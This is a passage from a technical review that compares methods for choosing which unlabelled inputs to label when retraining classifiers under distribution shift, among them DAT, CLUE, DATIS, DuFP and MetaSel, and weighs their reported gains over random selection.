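The earlier comparison of six methods, which did not include DAT, used the same cases. With a fully OOD pool, random selection ranked first in 90 of them. When DAT was added, it ranked first in 39 of those 90, and random selection stayed first in the other 51. DAT also ranked first in 27 cases where a method other than random selection had previously been best.

DAT therefore beat random selection in at least 66 of the 192 cases, and random selection beat DAT in at least 51. In the other 75, a third method came first, and the counts don't show which of the two did better. If the 117 decided cases were independent coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 66 to 51 would occur about one time in five. Many cases share a network or a pool, so the evidence is even weaker than that. At 80 per cent OOD the split is 86 to 28, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

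For the altered images, Hu and colleagues report only how often DAT ranked first or in the top three, not its accuracy, so its lead at 80 per cent OOD might be several points or a tenth of a point. DAT also had an advantage because the researchers had trained its detector on the same alterations and tuned δ for each collection, whereas random selection has nothing to tune.

It is easy to read too much into these counts. DAT came first 69 times on the fully familiar pool, more than any other method, although retraining on such a pool gained nothing on average. That pool has no altered images, so the eight alterations make no difference and its 192 cases contain only 24 distinct combinations of network and budget.

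### DAT without its detector

To see how much the detector contributes, Hu and colleagues also ran DAT without it, applying DAT's class-matched random selection to the whole pool. Averaged over all OOD shares, DAT's first-place finishes fell from 61.45 to 49.36 and its top-three finishes from 115 to 104. These figures are counts, although the table's caption describes the change as a drop in accuracy.

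Hu and colleagues conclude that taking the data distribution into account is critical. Yet DAT kept about four fifths of its first places without the detector, which suggests that class-matched random selection may supply much of its benefit. This is only an inference, because they did not also test a version that keeps the detector and drops the class matching.

Some of the remaining first places would also have gone to any method that resembles random selection. Suppose that a second, independent random selection had joined the six older methods instead of DAT. With a fully OOD pool, one random selection was best in 90 cases. Two equally good ones would together be best in at least 90 cases and at most 180, so each could expect between 45 and 90 first places. DAT without its detector had 55. The same calculation for the other OOD shares, assuming that this version of DAT also competed against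 those six methods, gives:

| OOD share | First places expected for a second random selection | First places of DAT without its detector | First places of full DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 to 90 | 55 | 66 |
| 90% | 43 to 86 | 58 | 82 |
| 80% | 38 to 75 | 71 | 86 |
| 70% | 32 to 64 | 67 | 79 |
| 50% | 15 to 29 | 44 | 58 |
| 10% | 4 to 7 | 33 | 38 |

When at least 80 per cent of the pool was OOD, class-matched random selection did no better than a second ordinary random selection might have. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that class matching helps in those pools. Full DAT exceeded the range of random selection results at 80 per cent OOD, so the detector may well help there.

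The results for mostly familiar pools are harder to explain. At an OOD share of 10 per cent, class-matched random selection came first 33 times, while ordinary random selection would be expected to do so seven times at most. But the two methods choose very similar sets, because matching makes only a small correction to a random sample from these pools. Either that correction matters far more than expected, or some other difference between the runs favoured DAT. Any such difference could also explain part of full DAT's lead.

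The detector's own contribution is uncertain for a similar reason. In a fully OOD pool it has nothing to separate, yet DAT ranked first 11 fewer times without it, almost as large a drop as the average of 12. The detector may still have helped by setting aside altered images that looked familiar, which the network perhaps already classified correctly. If it did not help, the counts can change by about 11 through chance alone, and the average drop is barely larger than that.

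### Natural shifts

For data whose shift was not computer-generated, Hu and colleagues report accuracy, so the size of DAT's lead is known. These are its average leads on fully OOD pools, in percentage points:

| DAT's lead over | Camera traps (iWildCam) | Film reviews (IMDb) | Messages (Newsgroups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.61 | 1.07 | 4.75 |
| Entropy | 9.25 | 0.42 | 9.85 |
| DeepGini | 8.60 | 0.55 | 11.12 |
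| MCP | 8.65 | 0.51 | 9.46 |
| DSA | ran out of memory | 0.44 | 8.77 |
| CES | ran out of memory | 2.66 | 30.10 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 30 points is DAT's lead over CES on the Newsgroups messages. CES did so badly there that random selection also beat it by about 25 points. DAT's lead over random selection there is less than a sixth of its lead over CES.

The camera-trap result is the most relevant to a wildlife reserve. DAT had the largest gain in all nine combinations of network and labelling budget, whether the network was trained on all the old photographs or on only 1,000 or 2,000. On average, it beat random selection by 1.61 percentage points, or about 206 more correct answers on the 12,791 test photographs.

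DAT's gains also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.83 points compared with 1.56 for random selection. If these figures describe the variation between the five repeats of each experiment, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A lead of 1.61 points in a single comparison would then be only suggestive. DAT led in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence, although they all share the same candidates and test photographs. The lower variation is itself useful, because a reserve would select and retrain once rather than average over five attempts.

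It is unclear which part of DAT produced the lead on the camera-trap photographs. Every candidate was OOD, so with a perfect detector DAT would have been class-matched random selection. The real detector misclassified some photographs as in-distribution, and DAT chose among those with DeepGini. This may have helped with the network trained on all the photographs, where DeepGini did well, but DeepGini was far worse than random selection with the two networks trained on few. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the test without the detector on these photographs.

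The 4.75-point lead on Newsgroups is substantial, but in this experiment the networks had to learn new topics rather than recognise old ones in new conditions. The original networks misclassified nearly all of the new messages, but matching their predicted classes could still help if messages on one new topic tend to receive the same wrong label. For example, if a network classifies most hockey messages as baseball and most medical ones as space, a selection spread over its predictions will also be spread over the new topics. Labelling matters much more than the choice between these two methods. In the main study, the Newsgroups networks gained about 45 points on average from a 10 per cent budget when the whole pool was OOD.

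On the film reviews, no method could gain much, because even retraining on every new review improved accuracy by less than 3 points. This may be because the networks learned little from the new reviews in five epochs. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the new reviews may be similar to the old ones, but that is less likely, because their networks were 18 to 19 points less accurate on the new reviews before retraining.

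The small differences on film reviews are partly chance. With only two classes, entropy, DeepGini and MCP should all select the same reviews, yet DAT's lead over them ranges from 0.42 to 0.55 points. This 0.13-point spread can come only from randomness in retraining or in the handling of ties. Random selection did worse than those three metrics even though every candidate was OOD, so the 70 per cent threshold from the image experiments does not hold here.

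DAT came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and budget on the two text collections. Adding the camera-trap results brings the total to 19 of 21. DAT was less consistent on altered images, where it came first in about 41 per cent of cases with OOD shares of 70 per cent or more.

### A benchmark by another group

In their 2026 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.01 points for DAT and 4.04 for random selection. DAT's average covers the 22 classification settings, while random selection's also includes the eight steering settings, so the two are not directly comparable. On 18 of the 22 classification settings, random selection gained an average of 4.65 points and DAT gained 4.48.

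That small difference depends on one setting, the adversarial digits. Without it, DAT averages 2.71 points and random selection 2.67. Here are some of the individual results, as changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Data | DAT | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial | +34.48 | +38.34 |
| Film reviews, adversarial | +9.07 | +7.49 |
| Android apps, adversarial | +6.21 | +5.45 |
| Android apps, another collection | +9.27 | +8.81 |
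| Digits, another collection | +5.88 | +5.97 |
| Film reviews, corrupted text | +6.00 | +6.14 |
| Film reviews with customer reviews | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| Digits, no shift (LeNet-1) | +3.84 | +3.94 |

Random selection led in 11 of the 18 settings and DAT in five, with two ties. But eight settings contained only ordinary test data, which DAT was not designed for, and random selection led in six of those and tied in two. In the ten settings with a shift, each method led in five. Many of the differences are a few tenths of a point, and Zhang and colleagues ran each of these methods only three times, so the counts are rough.

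On the adversarial digits, DAT's selection was clearly unrepresentative of the pool. The network's accuracy on the inputs DAT chose differed from its accuracy on the whole pool by 23 points, compared with 4 points for random selection. This may be why DAT gained less there. But DAT's selection was also less representative than random selection on the adversarial film reviews, where DAT gained more.

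The benchmark's penalty for finding errors hardly affects DAT on the film reviews. DAT found at most 17 more errors than random selection in a pool of 25,000, and removing 17 errors changes the starting accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

DAT still trailed random selection when the labelling budget was larger. With 500 to 1,000 labels for ordinary film reviews, random selection gained 4.5 points and DAT gained 3.9. Zhang and colleagues also tested two pools with altered class frequencies. When high digits were common, DAT gained 1.21 points and random selection gained 0.93. When most of the film reviews were negative, DAT gained only 0.10 points and random selection gained 1.28.

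### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies tested different conditions. No pool in the benchmark was more than half OOD, so it did not test the range above 70 per cent, where Hu and colleagues found DAT's largest leads. But their image experiments also included half-OOD pools, on which DAT ranked first 58 times and random selection 22 times. The benchmark did not reproduce that advantage.

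The studies selected different numbers of inputs, which may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues mostly selected 50 to 200 inputs, at most 2 per cent of a pool of 10,000 digits, while Hu and colleagues selected up to 10 per cent. DAT may also have come first in many of the 2022 cases by margins too small to show clearly in an average gain, but nobody can check this without its accuracies on altered images.

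The two groups may also have tested different versions of DAT. Zhang and colleagues describe it as choosing uncertain ID inputs and random OOD inputs, and do not mention class matching. If their version leaves out that step, the benchmark tests only part of the method. Class matching could then explain much of DAT's lead in 2022, but favourable settings in the original tests could also explain it. Running both versions on the same pools, at OOD shares from 50 to 100 per cent, would distinguish between these explanations.

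DAT did better in the benchmark at finding distinct faults. It was in the statistically best group in 7 of the 22 classification settings, second only to DSA, which was in that group in 12. On ordinary film reviews, DAT's selections covered five to eight groups of errors, compared with three or four for random selection. A team that wants to diagnose a text classifier could therefore have reason to use DAT even if retraining on its selections brings no extra accuracy.

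Computing time is a minor consideration. DAT took roughly 50 seconds to choose 200 inputs, and random selection took less than a hundredth of a second, but an expert would need far longer to label the inputs than either method took to select them.

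## Which other methods combine uncertainty with coverage of the new data?

Several methods select uncertain inputs that also cover the new data. Unlike DAT, they don't first sort the candidates into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The best evidence that combining uncertainty with coverage can beat random selection when every candidate is out-of-distribution (OOD) comes from a method called CLUE, which led by an average of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Tests of similar methods often count errors instead of measuring accuracy after retraining, or don't compare the method with random selection.

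### Uncertain and varied sets

DeepGD searches for a set of candidates that is both uncertain and varied. It scores each set on the average DeepGini score of its members and on geometric diversity, which is large when the images have very different features. These aims can conflict, because the most uncertain candidates may look alike. For a budget of b labels, the search works as follows:

1. Draw 700 random sets of b candidates.
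2. Combine pairs of sets. Take the most uncertain members of both to make one new set, and use the leftovers to make another. Replace any duplicates with random candidates.
3. In most of the new sets, find the 2 per cent of members with the lowest DeepGini scores, and replace the half of them that add least to the set's diversity.
4. Keep the sets with the best scores and repeat for 300 rounds.
5. Discard every set that another set beats on both scores. From the rest, choose the set closest to an ideal point, which combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity that any of them reached.

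The formula for the last step uses both scores on their original scales. With ten classes, an average DeepGini score cannot exceed 0.9, whereas the diversity scores of two example sets in *DeepGD* differ by about five. Diversity would therefore largely determine the final choice unless the software rescales the scores.

The retraining test covered six combinations of network and image collection. The researchers selected 300 images from the ordinary test set, added them to the original training data and trained the networks further. They then measured accuracy on sheared, rotated, zoomed, blurred and brightened copies of the test images. The pool contained no OOD images, so the test shows how well labels for familiar images prepare a network for altered ones. These are the gains in percentage points (MaxP ranks inputs by one minus the highest class probability):

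| Data (network) | MaxP | DeepGini | ATS | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12-layer network) | 5.35 | 5.12 | 4.62 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | 4.12 | 3.45 | 5.97 | 6.18 |
| MNIST (LeNet-1) | 13.18 | 13.24 | 13.19 | 14.76 |
| MNIST (LeNet-5) | 13.02 | 12.92 | 13.08 | 15.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST (LeNet-4) | 7.33 | 7.41 | 7.62 | 7.69 |
| SVHN, house numbers (LeNet-5) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

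DeepGD gained the most in all six cases, beating ATS by an average of 1.2 points. But the test doesn't show whether DeepGD beats random selection, which it didn't include.

The test also had no comparison run in which the networks were retrained without newly labelled images. The researchers had deliberately undertrained some networks to leave room for improvement, and LeNet-5 classified only 87.85 per cent of ordinary digits correctly before retraining. More training on the old images alone might have raised that figure. MaxP, DeepGini and ATS all improved LeNet-1's accuracy on ordinary digits by 10.39 or 10.40 percentage points. These similar gains suggest that the extra training mattered more than the choice of which images to label.

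In the fault-finding test, random selection with 300 labels revealed 17 to 25 per cent of the estimated distinct faults, while DeepGD revealed 53 to 64 per cent with the same number. MaxP was only about two percentage points behind DeepGD on average, so most of DeepGD's advantage over random selection came from uncertainty rather than the search for variety.

DRE, the method Guo and colleagues proposed in *Robust Active Learning*, combines uncertainty and coverage by selecting a set whose entropy scores have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole pool. If 70 per cent of the candidates have low entropy, about 70 per cent of the selected inputs should too. DRE uses uncertainty to describe the pool, much as CES uses neuron outputs.

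Guo and colleagues designed DRE for networks that train on adversarial versions of the selected images. In that setting, no existing method beat random selection on robustness, which is accuracy on adversarial images, but DRE beat it by up to 3.84 per cent. When used to select data for retraining networks that were already trained, DRE beat the other methods by up to 8.21 per cent. A random sample already has roughly the same entropy distribution as the pool, so DRE can improve on it only by matching that distribution more closely.

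### Evidence from the training data

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the network's own probabilities with evidence from its labelled training data. Their method, DATIS, finds the training inputs whose features are most similar to a candidate's, and checks whether their labels support the network's prediction. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, give the support for class c as:

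> support(c) = (total weight of the neighbours labelled c) ÷ (total weight of all the neighbours)

A neighbour at distance r has weight exp(−r² ÷ τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The uncertainty score is then:

> DATIS(x) = (highest support for any other class) ÷ (support for the predicted class)

Suppose the network gives a photograph a 0.98 probability of being an ocelot. Its four nearest neighbours in the training data are two gray foxes, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and two ocelots, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The support is 0.75 for gray fox and 0.25 for ocelot, so the score is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. DATIS would rank this photograph high, while DeepGini would rank it near the bottom.

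DATIS then compares the selected inputs with each other and removes those so close together that they may reveal the same fault. This makes the selection more varied but does not make it match the proportions of the pool.

Li, Xu and colleagues report that DATIS did significantly better than 15 other methods across eight test cases, both at revealing faults and at selecting data for retraining. *CAFD* also describes DATIS as one of the most effective uncertainty methods. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested its ranking step alone in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, and that step found errors earlier than DeepGini in only 4 of 18 cases. Both results could be right, since the later test left out the step that avoids duplicates.

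DATIS can also miss inputs that are far from the training data, because the support values always add up to one, however far away the neighbours are. A photograph unlike anything in the training data gets a score of zero if its nearest neighbours all belong to the predicted class. Li, Chen and colleagues designed DuFP partly to catch such cases. They will present it at the 2026 conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE).

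DuFP pairs ambiguity, meaning that another class is nearly as plausible as the predicted one, with atypicality, meaning that the input is far from the training examples of its predicted class. For each class, it measures how far the candidate's features are from nearby training examples. Let r_pred be that distance for the predicted class and r_rival the distance for its strongest competitor. If all classes are equally common and inputs have d features, the formulas simplify to:

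> log(ambiguity) = d × log(r_pred ÷ r_rival)
>
> log(atypicality) = d × log(r_pred) + a constant

Suppose the network classifies two photographs as ocelots. The first is 2 units from the ocelots and 4 from the foxes, and the second is 6 units from the ocelots and 12 from the foxes. They have the same ambiguity because the ratio of the distances is one half in both cases, but the second has higher atypicality. DuFP rescales both logarithms to between zero and one across the candidates, then normally weights ambiguity by 0.8 and atypicality by 0.2.

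DuFP combines two signs of a likely error, but it scores candidates one at a time, so it can select duplicates and leave parts of the pool uncovered. It may also favour odd photographs unlike any the network will later receive.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods on six data sets. For each data set they used a clean pool, a corrupted pool and a pool in which half the inputs were adversarial. They measured how early the errors appeared in each method's ranking, on a scale where a random order scores about 50 per cent. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. Its average lead over DeepGini was 2.4 percentage points on the clean pools, 1.5 on the corrupted pools and 6.7 on the half-adversarial pools.

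DeepGini, which ranks inputs by ordinary uncertainty, did no better than a random order on the half-adversarial pools of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, scoring between 49.6 and 51.6 per cent. DuFP scored between 55.6 and 66.8 per cent. However, Li, Chen and colleagues did not retrain any network on the selected inputs, and DSA's results show that a method can find many errors and still choose poor training data.

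### Clusters weighted by uncertainty

Active domain adaptation is active learning for a new domain, meaning a new source or style of data. It starts with a network trained on one domain, such as photographs, and a pool of unlabelled inputs from another, such as sketches. Labelling usually takes several rounds, as in other active learning. The whole pool is OOD, so this is close to the case where test selection most needs a method better than random selection.

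CLUE (clustering uncertainty-weighted embeddings) comes from Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*. In a round with b labels, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on every unlabelled candidate. Record its entropy, H(x), and its features, φ(x), which are the activations just before the final layer.
2. Choose b starting points, called centres, that are spread out among the candidates.
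3. Assign each candidate to the centre nearest to its features, which gives b clusters.
4. Move each centre to the weighted average of its cluster, with entropy as the weight.
5. Repeat the assignment and the averaging until the centres stop moving. Then label the candidate nearest to each centre.

The weighted average for cluster k, with both sums taken over its members, is:

> centre_k = Σ H(x) φ(x) ÷ Σ H(x)

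Suppose a cluster contains three photographs with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 4. The ordinary average is 1.67, so plain clustering would label the nearest photograph, the one at 1. If their entropies are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the entropy-weighted average is 3.3, and CLUE labels the photograph at 4. The weighting shifts labels toward uncertain parts of the pool, but CLUE still spreads them over b clusters. Similar frames tend to fall into the same cluster, where only one of them is labeled.

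Prabhu and colleagues tested CLUE on DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 classes, with styles that include photographs, clip art, paintings and quick drawings. They labelled 500 images in each of ten rounds and repeated every experiment three times. In one version they retrained on the new labels alone. In another they used minimax entropy (MME), a training method that also learns from the old labelled images and the unlabelled new ones. Averaged over four shifts, the accuracy on the new domain was:

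| Method | New labels alone: 1,000 labels | 2,000 | 5,000 | MME: 1,000 labels | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5% | 42.9% | 47.5% | 42.1% | 45.7% | 49.8% |
| Entropy | 38.1% | 41.3% | 46.4% | 40.4% | 43.5% | 48.2% |
| CoreSet | 38.4% | 41.3% | 45.6% | 41.4% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| CLUE | 40.7% | 44.3% | 48.6% | 43.1% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

CoreSet selects inputs that are far apart in the network's features, without considering uncertainty. CoreSet and entropy both did worse than random selection in every column, while CLUE beat random selection by 1.0 to 1.5 points. In a test on one of the shifts, CLUE did significantly worse with equal weights for all candidates. Uncertainty therefore helped when clustering also spread the labels out, although selecting by uncertainty alone was worse than selecting at random.

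The choice of training method mattered at least as much as the choice of images. Random selection with MME training was 1.2 to 1.4 points more accurate than CLUE selection with training on the new labels alone, at all three budgets. A team with limited time might gain more from improving its retraining than from replacing random selection.

These tests slightly favoured CLUE, because Prabhu and colleagues used labelled validation images from one of the four new domains to set how much influence uncertainty has. They used the default setting on two other shifts, with mixed results. When a network trained on house numbers was retrained on handwritten digits using only the new labels, CLUE reached 83.9 per cent with 30 labels, compared with 77.7 for random selection. With 150 labels, random selection was slightly ahead, at 95.2 per cent to 94.5.

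In a mixed pool, CLUE might not need a separate OOD detector. Networks usually have low entropy on familiar inputs, so those inputs would have little influence on the centres. But unfamiliar inputs that the network confidently misclassifies would also have little influence. Prabhu and colleagues took all their candidates from the new domain, so their results don't show how CLUE compares with DAT at an OOD share of 50 or 80 per cent.

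### Why entropy sometimes wins on a fully unfamiliar pool

A newer comparison, *Certainty and Uncertainty Guided Active Domain Adaptation* (2025), found the opposite for entropy. It used Office-Home, which has images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Without labels from the new style, a network's average accuracy was 58.3 per cent. After five rounds of labelling, accuracy was 67.9 per cent with random selection, 70.2 with entropy and 65.1 with CoreSet. Entropy beat random selection on 11 of the 12 pairs of old and new styles and tied on the other.

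The accuracy of the original network may explain the difference. On the four DomainNet shifts it was between 11.9 and 40.6 per cent before any labelling, much lower than on Office-Home. The Office-Home pairs also differ among themselves in the way this explanation predicts:

| Original accuracy on the new style | Number of pairs | Entropy's average lead over random selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
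| 38 to 52% | 5 | 0.9 |
| 59 to 77% | 7 | 3.5 |

The OOD share was 100 per cent throughout, so it can't explain this variation. The result fits the altered-image experiments, which also suggested that the original network's accuracy is a better guide than the OOD share.

The evidence for this is limited. The 12 pairs reuse the same four styles, and the grouping by accuracy was not part of the study's design. The DomainNet results only partly support the idea. With MME and 5,000 labels, entropy beat random selection by 0.9 points on the easiest shift but trailed it by 5.3 on the hardest. With new labels alone, entropy trailed by 2.0 points on the easiest shift and 1.3 on the hardest.

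Random selection remains a standard baseline in this field. For example, *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage* (2026) compares its method with random selection and CLUE on three image collections. Test-selection papers would be easier to interpret if their retraining experiments included the same baselines.

### Fine-tuned and pretrained models

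MetaSel selects tests for a network that has already been fine-tuned, by comparing it with the version from before fine-tuning. If the old version classifies a photograph as a gray fox and the new one classifies it as an ocelot, the photograph probably lies where fine-tuning moved a decision boundary, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that errors are more likely there. A disagreement can also mean that fine-tuning corrected an old mistake, so MetaSel doesn't rely on disagreement alone.

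Instead, it trains a small neural network to predict which inputs the fine-tuned network will misclassify. The predictor uses both networks' raw class scores, the differences between them, whether the two predictions agree, and how familiar the input is to each network. The predictor learns from the labelled images used for fine-tuning, plus old test images that resemble the new data. A reserve could use it to choose a second batch of images to label after fine-tuning the classifier on the first.

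Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested MetaSel on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, with weak, medium and strong shifts and budgets of 1 to 10 per cent. They scored each method by the number of errors it found, as a share of the most the budget allowed. On average, MetaSel scored 28 to 56 per cent higher than the method that most often came second, and it stayed ahead at all three strengths of shift. The ten competitors included DATIS and DeepGini but not random selection. The experiment did not vary the share of the pool that was OOD or test retraining on the selected images.

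Li, Chen and colleagues' experiments included three pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, that classify news stories or encyclopaedia entries. The third was DeiT, an image classifier. The corrupted text contained typing errors, wrong autocompletions and badly translated words. These scores show how early each ranking found the errors, with a small ordinary network in the first row for comparison:

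| Data (network) | DeepGini: clean | Corrupted | Half adversarial | DuFP: clean | Corrupted | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | 77.2% | 70.1% | 49.6% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet-100, photographs (DeiT) | 86.9% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| AG News, news stories (BERT) | 85.1% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| DBpedia, encyclopaedia entries (BERT) | 90.7% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 95.6% | 81.8% | 84.7% |

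DeepGini far outperformed a random order with all three transformers, even on the half-adversarial pools. This is encouraging for uncertainty methods, but pretraining may not be the reason. The data sets differ in classes and error rates, and the text attacks differ from the image attacks. Moving from the corrupted pools to the half-adversarial ones changes both the OOD share and the kind of shift, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either.

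These results apply only to classification. DuFP needs a predicted class and labelled training examples of that class, and Li, Chen and colleagues say it cannot be used directly on systems that generate text. A chatbot's answer can be partly wrong, or wrong in a way that no fixed list of classes covers. A team would have to decide what counts as an error before selecting prompts for labelling.

For large pretrained models, how a team retrains may matter much more than which inputs it labels. Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 on camera-trap images in two ways, and the resulting accuracies differed by 29 points. That difference is about twenty times CLUE's largest average lead over random selection on DomainNet.
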